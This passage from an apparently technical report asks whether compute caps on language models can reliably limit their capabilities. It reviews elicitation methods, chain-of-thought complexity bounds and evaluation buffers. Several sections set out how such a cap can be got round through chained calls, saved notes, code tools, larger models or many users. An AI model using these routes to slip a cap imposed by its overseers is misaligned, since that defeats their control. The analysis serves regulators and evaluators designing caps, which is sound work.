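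Later methods avoid some of the original method's computation or running time. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the original picks positions for rewriting uniformly, although the text could plausibly have taken another direction at only a few of them. Their version concentrates the rewrites at those few. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several texts in parallel instead of rewriting one repeatedly. It matched or beat the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. The saving in total computation may be smaller, because working in parallel shortens the running time but does not necessarily reduce the amount of work.

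*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) compares a power-weighted vote with an ordinary one over the same eight samples, so both use the same compute for generation. The power-weighted vote scored 1.8 to 18.5 points lower in all six settings across a mathematics benchmark and a physics benchmark. On programming tasks, it helped two models and hurt a third.

Large differences between the weights may explain the losses. To make samples from p represent p⁴, each sample must be weighted in proportion to p³. An answer ten times as probable as another then counts a thousand times as much, so one sample can outweigh the other seven combined. A gentler weighting from the same paper beat the ordinary vote in five of nine settings, tied in one and lost by at most one point in the other three.

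### Several methods with the same budget

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of improving an agent, giving each the same budget of 8 GPU-hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. The methods included making more or longer attempts, refining the prompt, redesigning the agent's workflow and training the model on its own successes. The agent ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and worked on 36 exercises from a security competition for high school students.

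With this budget, success rose from a baseline of 58% to over 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The options can be compared fairly because they had equal budgets, but the baseline did not get the eight hours, so the increase over it includes the effect of extra compute. Training the model also changed its weights. Repeated attempts needed no separate verifier, because it is clear when the agent has solved an exercise.

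### Equal or lower token cost

Some newer sampling methods hold the budget fixed or reduce it. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) scores the beginnings of many answers, completes only the most promising, and then takes a weighted vote. It compared this method with older confidence-weighted votes at total budgets of 100,000, 300,000 and one million tokens, and the new method did best on most combinations of dataset and model. At the largest budget, the older methods could complete about 54 answers from a Qwen model.

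*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reduced the number of tokens used for voting by deciding during sampling when to stop. Across 15 model-dataset combinations, its vote scored 79.54% with 17.6% of the tokens needed for 256 samples, while the same voting rule with all 256 samples scored 79.71%. However, voting accuracy usually levels off well before 256 samples, so always taking about 45 samples, which would use the same reduced token budget, might have scored nearly as well.

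A method can also improve a model's output by guiding its choice of tokens as it writes. *TARo* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and scored 64.8% on MATH, while a vote over eight samples scored 56.4% with an estimated four times as much compute. On a set of medical questions, though, the vote scored slightly higher, at 10.6% to 9.8%.

### Better methods and larger budgets

None of the largest increases in this record has been shown to occur at equal inference compute with unchanged weights. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, the methods needed either training or more inference compute. Power sampling used at least nine times as many tokens, and Wei and colleagues' improved agents had a budget that the baseline lacked. GPT-4's rise from 2.7% to 28.3% could be largely due to a better scaffold, but without token counts we can't separate the scaffold's effect from that of a larger budget.

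The gains demonstrated at roughly equal compute are smaller or depend on a weak baseline. Lowering the temperature added 8 to 19 points on MATH, but the baseline was sampling at temperature 1, which is a poor choice for mathematics. The gentler weighting improved on an ordinary vote in only about half the settings. The scaffold comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues also started from a weak baseline.

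Unchanged models can therefore score much higher than they did in their first tests, but most of the proven increases came with larger budgets. There is less evidence on how far a better method could raise a score at a fixed compute budget, because few studies rerun an old model with a new method and count all the compute used by both the old and new methods.

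## What can be proved about a capped model

Experiments can show that a strategy reaches some score within a budget, but not that every other strategy falls short of it. That takes a proof of the form

P(s) ≤ U for every strategy s in a class S.

The result is useful only if S includes the strategies people might use and U is well below 100%. A cap limits the number of attempts, the length of the text and the computation, and each of these limits could give an upper bound.

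### The number of attempts

Suppose one attempt from a fixed prompt succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances:

Pr[some attempt succeeds] ≤ p + p + … + p = np.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most kp. Unlike the formula for pass@k, this bound does not require the attempts to be independent. If p is one in a million and the cap allows 1,000 attempts, the chance of success is at most 0.1%. Selecting an answer by vote or with a verifier cannot raise this limit.

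An evaluator still has to estimate p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If N attempts all fail, p could be as high as about 3/N, since at that rate N failures in a row happen about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million attempts, all of them failures.

The bound covers only complete attempts from one prompt, so a search over partial answers can easily beat it. In the earlier beam search example, each of an answer's 50 tokens had a 0.8 chance of being right, so complete attempts rarely succeeded. With a perfect checker for each token, a search would finish that answer after generating about 63 tokens on average.

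A different prompt also changes p. If it raises p to one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time. A version of the bound covering every strategy with n calls would be np*, where p* is the highest success probability of any single call the strategy could make. But p* is a maximum over all prompts, including those that contain most of the solution, so finding it is as hard as the original problem.

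### The length of the answer

A model that can write at most B tokens cannot write an acceptable answer if the shortest one is longer than B tokens. This holds for every prompt and every set of weights. For example, a model capped at 100,000 output tokens cannot write a 200,000-token program.

The bound applies to the shortest acceptable answer, which may be much shorter than the usual one. It also applies only to text the model writes itself, since a program of a few dozen tokens can print a million numbers if something else runs it.

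This bound has no effect on most tasks. A password or a one-line bug fix takes only a few tokens to write, and the difficulty is in finding it. A stronger bound would have to limit the work of finding the answer.

### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, and in each layer, attention can draw on all the preceding tokens. If the model has to answer immediately, the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Each token of a chain of thought gives it another pass through the layers.

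In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how this affects yes-or-no problems with inputs of n tokens. The result in the third row of the table assumes a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation step, and the result in the fourth also assumes a small change to attention.

| Reasoning steps | Problems that some transformer can solve |
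|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits of fixed depth whose gates test whether enough inputs are on |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n memory |
| About n | All pattern-recognition problems that need only a fixed amount of memory, but none that need much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

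Deciding whether a route connects two points in a directed graph and solving linear equations both probably lie outside TC⁰, though this depends on standard but unproven conjectures about complexity. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), Feng and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion about linear equations and showed that a chain of thought makes them solvable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a limit that does not depend on a conjecture. To apply L functions one after another without reasoning steps, a transformer with L layers needs a width that grows at least as fast as some power of the input length.

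The time limits come from counting operations. With n input tokens and t reasoning steps, the model processes n + t tokens, and each attends to at most n + t others. That makes at most (n + t)² pairs, which is no more than 2(n² + t²). Conversely, a suitable transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer solves in about t reasoning steps, then

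TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

apart from logarithmic factors on the right. A model that writes about n tokens therefore cannot solve a problem that needs n³ time, once n is large enough.

The time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) shows that if t₂ grows faster than t₁ · log t₁, some problem can be solved in time t₂ but not in time t₁. The proof builds a program D that takes the code of another program M as input, runs M on that code for up to time t₁, and gives the opposite answer. D needs only slightly more time than t₁. No program that runs within t₁ can agree with D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own code.

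Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a version for reasoning steps. The inclusions above already give a rough one, since for t ≥ n

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊊ TIME(t⁴) ⊆ CoT(t⁴),

where ⊊ means that the second class is strictly larger. So some problems are solvable with t⁴ steps but not with t. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues add filler to the input, which makes the same number of steps smaller in relation to the input's length. With this device they show that if t^(1+ε) steps solved nothing more than t steps, then t^(1+2ε) would solve nothing more either, and so on up to t⁴, which contradicts the rough version. Even t^1.01 steps therefore solve some problem that t steps cannot.

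The theorem shows that a larger cap lets a transformer solve more problems, but not that anybody cares about the additional ones. *Hallucination Stations* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the time hierarchy theorem. It claims that a language model, or an agent built on one, must hallucinate on any task of complexity O(n³) or higher, because the model has only about N² operations for a prompt of N tokens. But O(n³) is an upper limit on an algorithm's running time, and a faster algorithm may exist, as it does for multiplying matrices. A model that writes a chain of thought also gets more operations with every token. For every problem in P, including those that need n³ time, there is a transformer that solves it with a chain of thought of polynomial length.

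### Proved minimum numbers of steps

Proving that a capped model can't do a particular task requires showing that the task needs many steps. One approach is to compare the transformer with ordinary algorithms. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) time, and one pass through the transformer takes about n², then no chain of thought that solves the problem can be much shorter than t(n)/n². Otherwise, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, point out that this rarely helps, because almost no specific problem has a proved minimum time above n.

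Since 2025, researchers have proved minimum chain-of-thought lengths for some tasks directly from the structure of transformers. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume that each attention head looks at exactly one earlier position. They show that if the chain of thought grows more slowly than the input, fixing fewer than half of the input symbols can settle the answer, whatever the rest are. This can't happen with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, because flipping any free bit changes the answer. A chain of thought for parity must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input. Multiplication, finding a median and graph reachability also need chains of at least linear length.

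Such a proof is not obvious, even for parity. Parity depends on every bit, but so does whether all the bits are ones. A model can decide the latter without any reasoning steps, because one attention head can detect a zero.

Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit how much information can cross any dividing line in the text while the model produces one token. At most a bits of summary and b individual tokens can cross it, however long the input is. They construct pairs of inputs that have different answers but give the model the same information at every step. The model then writes the same chain of thought for both and gets one of them wrong. This proves a linear minimum for three problems:

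- Majority asks whether a string contains more ones than zeros.
- Triplet matching asks whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of m.
- Reachability asks whether a route connects two points in a directed graph. Here the minimum grows with the number of connections.

A chain can sometimes be shorter than the input. For example, following k pointers through a list takes only k steps, even if the list is much longer.

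These minimums depend on how the proof idealises attention. A single threshold gate can compute majority, so majority lies in TC⁰, and a transformer that can average exactly over all its input needs no reasoning steps to compute it. Under the limited flow of information that Tomlinson and colleagues assume, the number of steps needed grows linearly with input length. Some idealised transformers can also compute parity without reasoning steps, although trained ones struggle to learn it on long inputs. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an exact result relating the power of hard-attention transformers to a known measure of a function's complexity, but only for single-layer models.

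For majority, experiments support the stricter assumption. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 500 instances of each problem at each of six sizes, from n = 5 to n = 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance as n grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to n.

### Why these results say little about a named task

A linear minimum means that the number of steps is at least c · n for some constant c once n is large. The value of c matters a great deal in practice. With its internal reasoning switched off and a limit of 200 words, or about two per unit of n, GPT-5.2 solved triplet matching and reachability almost perfectly at n = 101. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 reasoning tokens on majority and triplet matching at the same size, or 80 to 90 per unit. Both results are consistent with a linear minimum, so a regulator cannot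 determine from the theorem alone whether a cap of 1,000 tokens would prevent either model from solving the problem.

The proofs also concern the worst case. They show that some inputs of each length need a long chain, but most might need only a short one. They apply only to models that are right on every input, so a model that is right on 99% of inputs might need far fewer steps.

Theorems about how the number of steps grows with input size do not apply to a specific task, because it is a single input. For any one yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer immediately. The theorems do not apply to a fixed benchmark either, because a program can store all the answers in a finite table. A model may have memorised some of these answers in training, and it needs very few steps to recall them.

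Many practical tasks have no clear input size either. Even when they do, the number of tokens a model uses need not follow the task's computational complexity. *LLM Complexity* (2026) found only weak correlations between the average output length of five open models on twelve algorithmic tasks and the tasks' ranking by worst-case running time. This is compatible with the GPT-5.2 results, which compared different sizes of one problem rather than different problems.

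Counting operations sets a limit without relying on asymptotic results. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens, plus the work of attention. Within a million tokens, it therefore cannot do anything that requires 10²⁵ operations. The best published methods for factoring a 2,048-bit number need far more than 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, but nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

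A proof that a model cannot do something holds for every set of weights, as long as the model fits the proof's assumptions. But a proof that transformers can do something shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

### A transformer that runs any program

The limits so far let the weights vary from problem to problem. Fixing the weights may not give a tighter bound. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input.

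The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, and the model runs the program in its chain of thought. Its instructions move along a tape, write a bit, jump to another line if the current cell holds a certain bit, or halt. The following program inverts one bit. For simplicity, it leaves out the two-bit code that distinguishes a zero from an empty cell.

| Line | Instruction | Text in the prompt |
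|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the current cell of tape A holds 1, jump to line 3 | A?+++@ |
| 1 | Write 1 on tape A | A1 |
| 2 | Halt | # |
| 3 | Write 0 on tape A | A0 |
| 4 | Halt | # |

The three plus signs mean "three lines ahead". Because jumps use a row of signs instead of a line number, 23 different tokens are enough to write any program, however long.

The chain of thought records what the machine does. If the cell holds 0, the model writes `/` to show that the machine did not jump, then `A1` and `#`. If the cell holds 1, it writes `=+++@` for the jump, then `A0` and `#`. The model has no tape, so it must reconstruct the machine's state from this record. It can find the machine's position by adding +1 for each move right and −1 for each move left, and attention can look up an earlier step with the same total. The input is also written as a record of the machine writing it onto the tape.

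A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes this transformer on the order of t · log t tokens. Qiu and colleagues chose the transformer's weights by hand, so the theorem does not apply to a model trained on text. Their main proof assumes exact arithmetic and attention only to the highest-scoring positions, though they also show that fairly low precision is enough.

A prompt can supply this transformer with any computable skill, so only the budget limits it, and no useful bound can rest on a skill missing from its weights. Each token records at most one elementary operation, so a cap of a million tokens allows at most a million operations, which an ordinary processor finishes in about a millisecond.

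### Universality in trained models

Two later results do concern trained models. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) both use a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two to the end according to its rules, and moves one symbol along. With the right set of rules, it can imitate any computer.

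The 2024 paper found a system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules of such a system correctly. The 2026 paper found one for a Llama 4 model and a system of 1,857 rules, using an automated search that learned from the rules the model got wrong. The model always picked the most probable token, so the same two symbols always gave the same result. Checking every rule once therefore proved that any longer computation would also be correct.

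However, a table with 1,857 entries could do everything the model does here. The universality comes from the loop around the model and from the string, which can grow without limit. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained models with random weights, once they had trained a separate code to translate the symbols. Universality therefore doesn't indicate what a model can do in practice.

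Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, so a failure to elicit that behaviour can in principle count as a failure of prompting. This need not hold under a compute cap, because a suitable prompt can exist while the computation it describes is far too long for the budget. Each rule takes a separate call that includes the system prompt, and a useful program may need billions of rules.

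### The information in a strategy

Choosing one strategy out of many takes information, and this gives one more candidate for an upper bound. Suppose K bits are enough to specify any strategy in S, so that S has 2^K members. No score is negative, so the best score is at most the sum of all the scores, and the sum is 2^K times the average:

max P(s) ≤ 2^K · average P(s).

Picking one of eight settings takes three bits. If the eight settings succeed 0.1% of the time on average, the best of them succeeds at most 0.8% of the time.

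The bound soon becomes useless for free text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Suppose the average prompt succeeds one time in a million. If the user can choose one token freely, the best prompt succeeds at most 5% of the time. With two tokens, the bound is 2,500, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. A 20-token prompt carries about 312 bits, so the bound is the average success rate multiplied by 2³¹², or about 10⁹⁴.

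Even a very low average does not make the bound useful. For 20-token prompts, the average would have to be below 10⁻⁹⁴, and a single prompt that always works, out of the 10⁹⁴ possible, would bring it up to that level. Showing that the average is low enough therefore requires already knowing that no such prompt exists. Spangher and colleagues' estimate of the best prompt does not solve this problem, because it covers only prompts that their sampling process might still produce.

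The inequality also gives the minimum information needed for a given improvement. Going from one success in a million to 50% is a factor of 500,000, so the choice of strategy must carry at least 19 bits. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves related results for search algorithms in general. If a random guess succeeds with probability p, an algorithm can reach success rate q on at most a fraction p/q of all problems, and finding a problem on which it has an advantage of b bits takes at least b bits of information. The paper also bounds the fraction of strategies that do well on a fixed problem.

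If a share f of strategies scores at least q, the average score is at least fq, so f is at most the average divided by q. With an average success rate of one in a million, at most two strategies in a million can succeed at least half the time. That makes good strategies hard to find by picking prompts at random, but two in a million of 10⁹⁴ prompts is still 2 × 10⁸⁸. People and prompt optimisers also use what they know about the task and what they learn from failed attempts, instead of picking at random.

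For one kind of task, the same reasoning gives a strong bound. Suppose the answer is an m-bit secret chosen at random, and the only way to test a guess is to submit it. Without a hint, n guesses succeed with probability at most n/2^m. A hint of K bits can raise this at most 2^K times:

Pr[success] ≤ n · 2^K / 2^m.

With a billion guesses and no hint, the chance of guessing a 128-bit secret is about 3 in 10³⁰. This holds for every prompt, scaffold, model and compute budget, because only the number of guesses matters. The bound fails if whoever writes the prompt has seen the secret, because a 20-token prompt can hold the secret twice over. It also doesn't cover most real codes, because an attacker usually has some public data to compute with. Security then depends on that computation being hard, which nobody has proved.

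### What a cap has to count

Limiting a model's tokens limits computation only if the model does all the computing. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compare a model that writes out every step in words with one that can run code. Checking ten million numbers in words takes at least ten million tokens, while writing a loop to do it takes a few dozen. To solve a system of 1,000 linear equations, a single call to a numerical library replaces a text with hundreds of millions of operations.

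Researchers have concluded that under any token budget, a model with a code tool can carry out strategies that a text-only model cannot, if the problem is large enough. Their proof assumes that the text-only model has no shortcut to writing out the steps. This is plausible for many algorithms but hard to prove, because it requires showing that no method takes fewer steps. Their token budget includes what the tool reads and returns but not the computation in between, so a short program can run for days without using any more of the budget. A compute cap therefore has to include the tools' operations, or limit their running time and hardware.

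Lin and Xu's other argument concerns information rather than compute. Their tool evaluates a random function with m-bit outputs, and a model without the tool can only guess an output, with probability 2^(−m) of being right. A real hash function is public, so a model could in principle calculate it step by step in text. But a database or search engine can return facts that the model could not derive with any amount of computation. A proof that covers such tools has to limit both what they contain and how long they run.

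The cap must also count the operations of every other model involved. If a small model can send its question to a larger one, or have the larger one choose among its answers, a cap on the small model's tokens limits neither the total computation nor the result. Counting every model's tokens isn't enough, because a larger model performs more operations per token.

Stored results are harder to count. Suppose a task needs 50 million tokens and the cap is 10 million per run. Five runs that each save their notes for the next can finish it without any of them exceeding the cap, because reading the notes uses far fewer tokens than producing them did. A cap meant to limit the task therefore has to count the work that went into any notes, tables or partial solutions a run receives. This is difficult when the material comes from another user or a public website, because the work that went into it may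 be unknown.

A cap on each call does little to limit what a chain of calls can compute, even if no notes are saved between runs. In the Lag system, each call writes only one or two symbols and a stop symbol, yet the chain can carry out any computation. To be effective, a limit has to cover all calls on the same task, and whoever enforces it has to recognise those calls even if they come from different accounts or describe the task differently.

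The first bound in this section also changes when many people try. If a million users each make 1,000 attempts, with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, each user has just under a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but about 1,000 of them will succeed. A per-user cap can therefore make success unlikely for any particular person without making it unlikely overall.

No meter can measure what people work out for themselves and type into the prompt. A useful hint from an expert may use no more tokens than a useless one from a beginner. So any bound on what a person can do with a capped model also depends on what that person already knows.

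## Whether a measured best score holds against future methods

No proof gives a useful upper bound for most tasks, so anyone who wants a compute cap to limit a model has to work from measured scores. A sceptic can object as follows:

1. What a cap allows is the maximum over all strategies that stay within it.
2. Tests cover only strategies that people already know.
3. Later strategies have raised the scores of unchanged models.
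4. Nothing shows that this has stopped.

Therefore, no measured score is an upper bound on what the capped model can do.

A measured score may still be evidence of what future methods will achieve, even though the argument shows that it is not a guarantee.

### Testing the premises

The maximum over all strategies is the right quantity for a permanent guarantee, but few decisions need one. A strategy that somebody invents in 2040 cannot do harm in 2027. Let A(t) be the best score within the cap that any strategy found by date t can reach, and let U be the maximum over all possible strategies. Then

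best known score ≤ A(t) ≤ U.

A regulator who reviews the cap every year needs an estimate of A one year ahead, which could be far below U. Who has access to the model also matters, because a strategy that only a few laboratories can build does not help anyone else.

Tests do not cover all the known strategies. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, left out adaptive branching and verifier-guided search. More testing could show whether such strategies beat the measured best score. If a model already solves nearly every task, future methods can raise its score only slightly.

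Later strategies have raised old models' scores, but most of the proven increases came with larger inference budgets or further training. Fixed weights and a capped inference budget would have ruled those out, so the record gives less reason to doubt that a measured best score will hold under these limits than for models in general.

It is uncertain whether the improvements will continue. Davidson and colleagues expect them to, because researchers keep combining methods and building on earlier ones. For example, the agent LATS outperformed ReAct, Reflexion and tree of thoughts. Davidson and colleagues also note that larger models often benefit more from new methods, but this is a reason to expect gains for future models, not existing ones. They think the gains from voting and best-of-n may be one-time, since there may not be a much better way to choose among candidates. They also suspect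 that using several methods on the same task has diminishing returns, and say the total room for improvement is unclear.

The first two premises are enough to show that a measured score is not a guarantee. Even if no later strategy had ever improved an old model, an untried one still might. Past gains are evidence that more will come, but a sceptic who uses them this way should also use their sizes to estimate how large future gains will be. If two models score 2% and 60% after equally careful testing, the one that scored 2% is more likely to remain below 70% next year.

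### The case that much ability remains unelicited

Davidson and colleagues argue that tests of dangerous capabilities give only lower bounds, and that later methods may raise those capabilities significantly. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as what it can practically produce within a finite budget. This concept is useful for describing what a test can miss. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so it makes little sense to ask whether it could ever produce a certain answer. Some behaviours are so probable that ordinary sampling finds them. Others are rare in a single attempt but appear over many attempts. Still others require a series of improbable steps, long-term planning or a tool.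 Which group a behaviour belongs to depends on the sampling method and the budget as well as on the model.

A search that checks each step can solve a task on which complete attempts almost never succeed, as in the earlier example of a 50-token answer. A test of complete attempts would therefore probably record zero successes on such a task, just as it would on a task the model could never do.

The number of people involved also supports this view. Davidson and colleagues point out that many of these methods are cheap to develop, so many more people can work on them than can train a frontier model. Users also have years to do so, while an evaluator may have a few weeks, and they may know much more about a particular task.

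Someone who believes that much ability remains unelicited should still be able to name tasks that a current model fails but would complete with a general scaffold and the same compute. Without such examples, the failures may simply reflect weak reasoning. For instance, a model that misunderstands unfamiliar code will not necessarily understand it better with a tidier context. But a lack of examples today is weak evidence about methods people will think of in three years.

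One could test this directly by running the best models from 18 months ago with today's methods, under their original compute caps, and comparing their scores with those of today's models. If the older models came close, it would show that the original tests had missed a great deal of what they could do. If they barely improved, large future gains for current models would look less likely, though still possible.

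### A measured score plus a margin

To make decisions from a lower bound, Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available methods and then adding a safety buffer. A developer would introduce protective measures, such as restricting access, at a capability level below the one that causes concern, so that the model could improve somewhat through better methods without reaching that level.

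Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described these numbers as conservative, to allow for a safety buffer. The numbers illustrate the method and may not describe current practice.

The size of such a buffer depends on how much a new strategy can improve the odds of success. Suppose the level of concern is a 50% success rate. The second column shows the factor by which a later strategy would have to multiply the odds to reach 50% from each trigger.

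| Success rate that triggers protection | Improvement in odds before 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99× |
| 5% | 19× |
| 10% | 9× |
| 25% | 3× |

GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 2.7% to 28.3%, which multiplied its odds of success by about 14. The same increase in odds would take a model from 10% to 61%, so the buffer would be too small. However, part of GPT-4's gain probably came from a larger compute budget, which an enforced cap would prevent, so the buffer for a capped model should be based on gains at equal compute.

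A trigger set at a low success rate also requires many runs. A model with a 10% chance of success on a task fails five runs in a row 59% of the time, so a test with five runs per task would often miss that it can succeed. With 30 runs, the chance that every run fails drops to 4%.

A margin can be reasonable only for a stated period, group of users and task. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can set a short period, because it can test the model again and withdraw access. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor how people use a model, and block risky enhancements, may need a smaller buffer and less exhaustive tests. If the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them, so the margin has to cover everything that users discover later, and the cap may be impossible to enforce. A gain on one task can also be a poor guide to gains on another. For example,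 teaching a model to use a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

Evaluators account for larger budgets more systematically than for better strategies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes a common practice of giving agents enough tokens for their scores to level off and reporting the score at that point. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against compute, with the test protocol stated. Both practices make the lower bound more informative, but neither allows for methods not yet invented.

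### Whether newer models leave less to find

A model that plans, checks its work and changes approach by itself may leave less for an outside strategy to improve. In partial support of this view, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from parallel attempts, and they suggest that these models get more out of a single long run. Stav and colleagues suggest something similar about separate rounds of revision.

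*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports a related pattern for teams of agents, in which coordination brought diminishing or negative returns once a single agent scored above about 45%. On sequential reasoning tasks, every multi-agent design it tested lowered performance by 39% to 70%.

The way developers train recent models is a further reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving tasks within some inference budget, so training favors good ways of using that budget. On tasks similar to those in training, the model may already have learned the easy improvements. Good performance is harder to reward on tasks without clear right answers, so the model could have more unused ability on those tasks. A cautious evaluator could assume that better methods would let the model do them as well as it does comparable trained tasks. This gives a rough estimate of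 the unused ability, but no guarantee.

Part of the narrowing may come from the benchmarks. Newer models solve more of the tasks in one run, so they have less room to improve, but they might gain as much as older ones on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions without feedback also helped newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, but somewhat more on HealthBench, with almost no trend on SWE-Bench Pro. With only six models, these trends are uncertain.

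Coordinated teams can still help a lot when the work divides well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports an 80.9% improvement on financial reasoning when one agent coordinated the others. The harm on sequential tasks widens the spread only by adding low scores, so it doesn't show that little improvement is left to find. A cap's reliability depends on how far a good strategy can score above a competent default.

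*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives more direct evidence that agents do not yet organise long work well. It compares agents with independent sampling on the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. If only the best sample counts and no two are equal, the best of ten samples beats one further sample ten times out of eleven, which is odds of ten to one. Independent sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points each time the budget grows tenfold.

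At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, so building on their earlier work was more useful than starting afresh. At larger budgets, their gains fell below that rate. This happened across four benchmarks, and four sizes of Qwen3.5 showed the same general pattern. The paper uses the point where an agent's gains drop below this rate to decide how many parallel sessions to run and how long each should be. An agent that organised its own work perfectly would restart whenever restarting was better, so no outside rule could improve on it.

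The evidence therefore suggests that some simple strategies help newer models less than older ones, mostly on tasks that the newer models already do well. It does not show that newer models are close to the best score they could reach within a fixed compute budget.

### Larger budgets and better strategies

A score can be too low because the test stopped too early or because it used the wrong strategy. Testing with more compute can fix the first problem. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how fast a score y was still rising at the end of a test by comparing it with the score at half the budget:

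g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If doubling the budget adds 0.2 points, g is about 0.7, and if it adds 0.6 points, g is about 2. They treated a g below 1 as weak growth. All six models still had a g above 1 on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as did all ten on a set of cybersecurity exercises at 50 million. Scores at lower budgets are therefore weak evidence of how well these models could do without a cap.

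If the cap is enforced and the test used the full amount, we don't need to know how the model performs with a larger budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. A tight cap stops a model trained with less compute from catching up this way. The study also found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it covered.

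Even when a larger budget barely improves an agent's score, another strategy might do better at the same budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens for an agent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The larger budget added almost nothing, even though the agent regularly reached its token limit, and the study suggests that the agent may have used the extra tokens without making progress. A scaffold that detected repeated failures and switched to a different approach might have used them better.

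On HealthBench, the gain from giving a single run more tokens did not indicate the gain from splitting those tokens among several runs. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, raising the budget for a single run from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Yet splitting the same 10 million tokens among ten runs raised the share of tasks solved in at least one run from 50% to 78%.

Testing above the cap can provide a margin for future strategies that differ only in using fewer tokens. Suppose a future scaffold solves the same tasks with a quarter of the tokens. At budget B, it would score what the present scaffold scores at 4B, so an evaluator can estimate that score now by running the present scaffold at 4B. In the earlier example of two scaffolds, testing the less efficient one at twice the cap would have predicted the other's score.

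This method covers strategies that save up to a chosen number of tokens on the same tasks, but not strategies that solve tasks the current scaffold would fail at any budget.

### Estimating the maximum from data

The most ambitious attempt to draw an empirical ceiling uses results from thousands of models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, combined results for about 5,000 existing models with more than 2,000 new evaluations on six benchmarks. They estimated a capability boundary, which is the high score that models built with a given amount of pre-training compute can reach after further training. With z as the base-10 logarithm of that compute, their curve is

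q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))).

The curve rises from y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L, and a and β determine where and how steeply it rises. It is fitted to the 98th percentile of scores instead of the maximum because outliers are common. The fitting method penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the scores lie above it.

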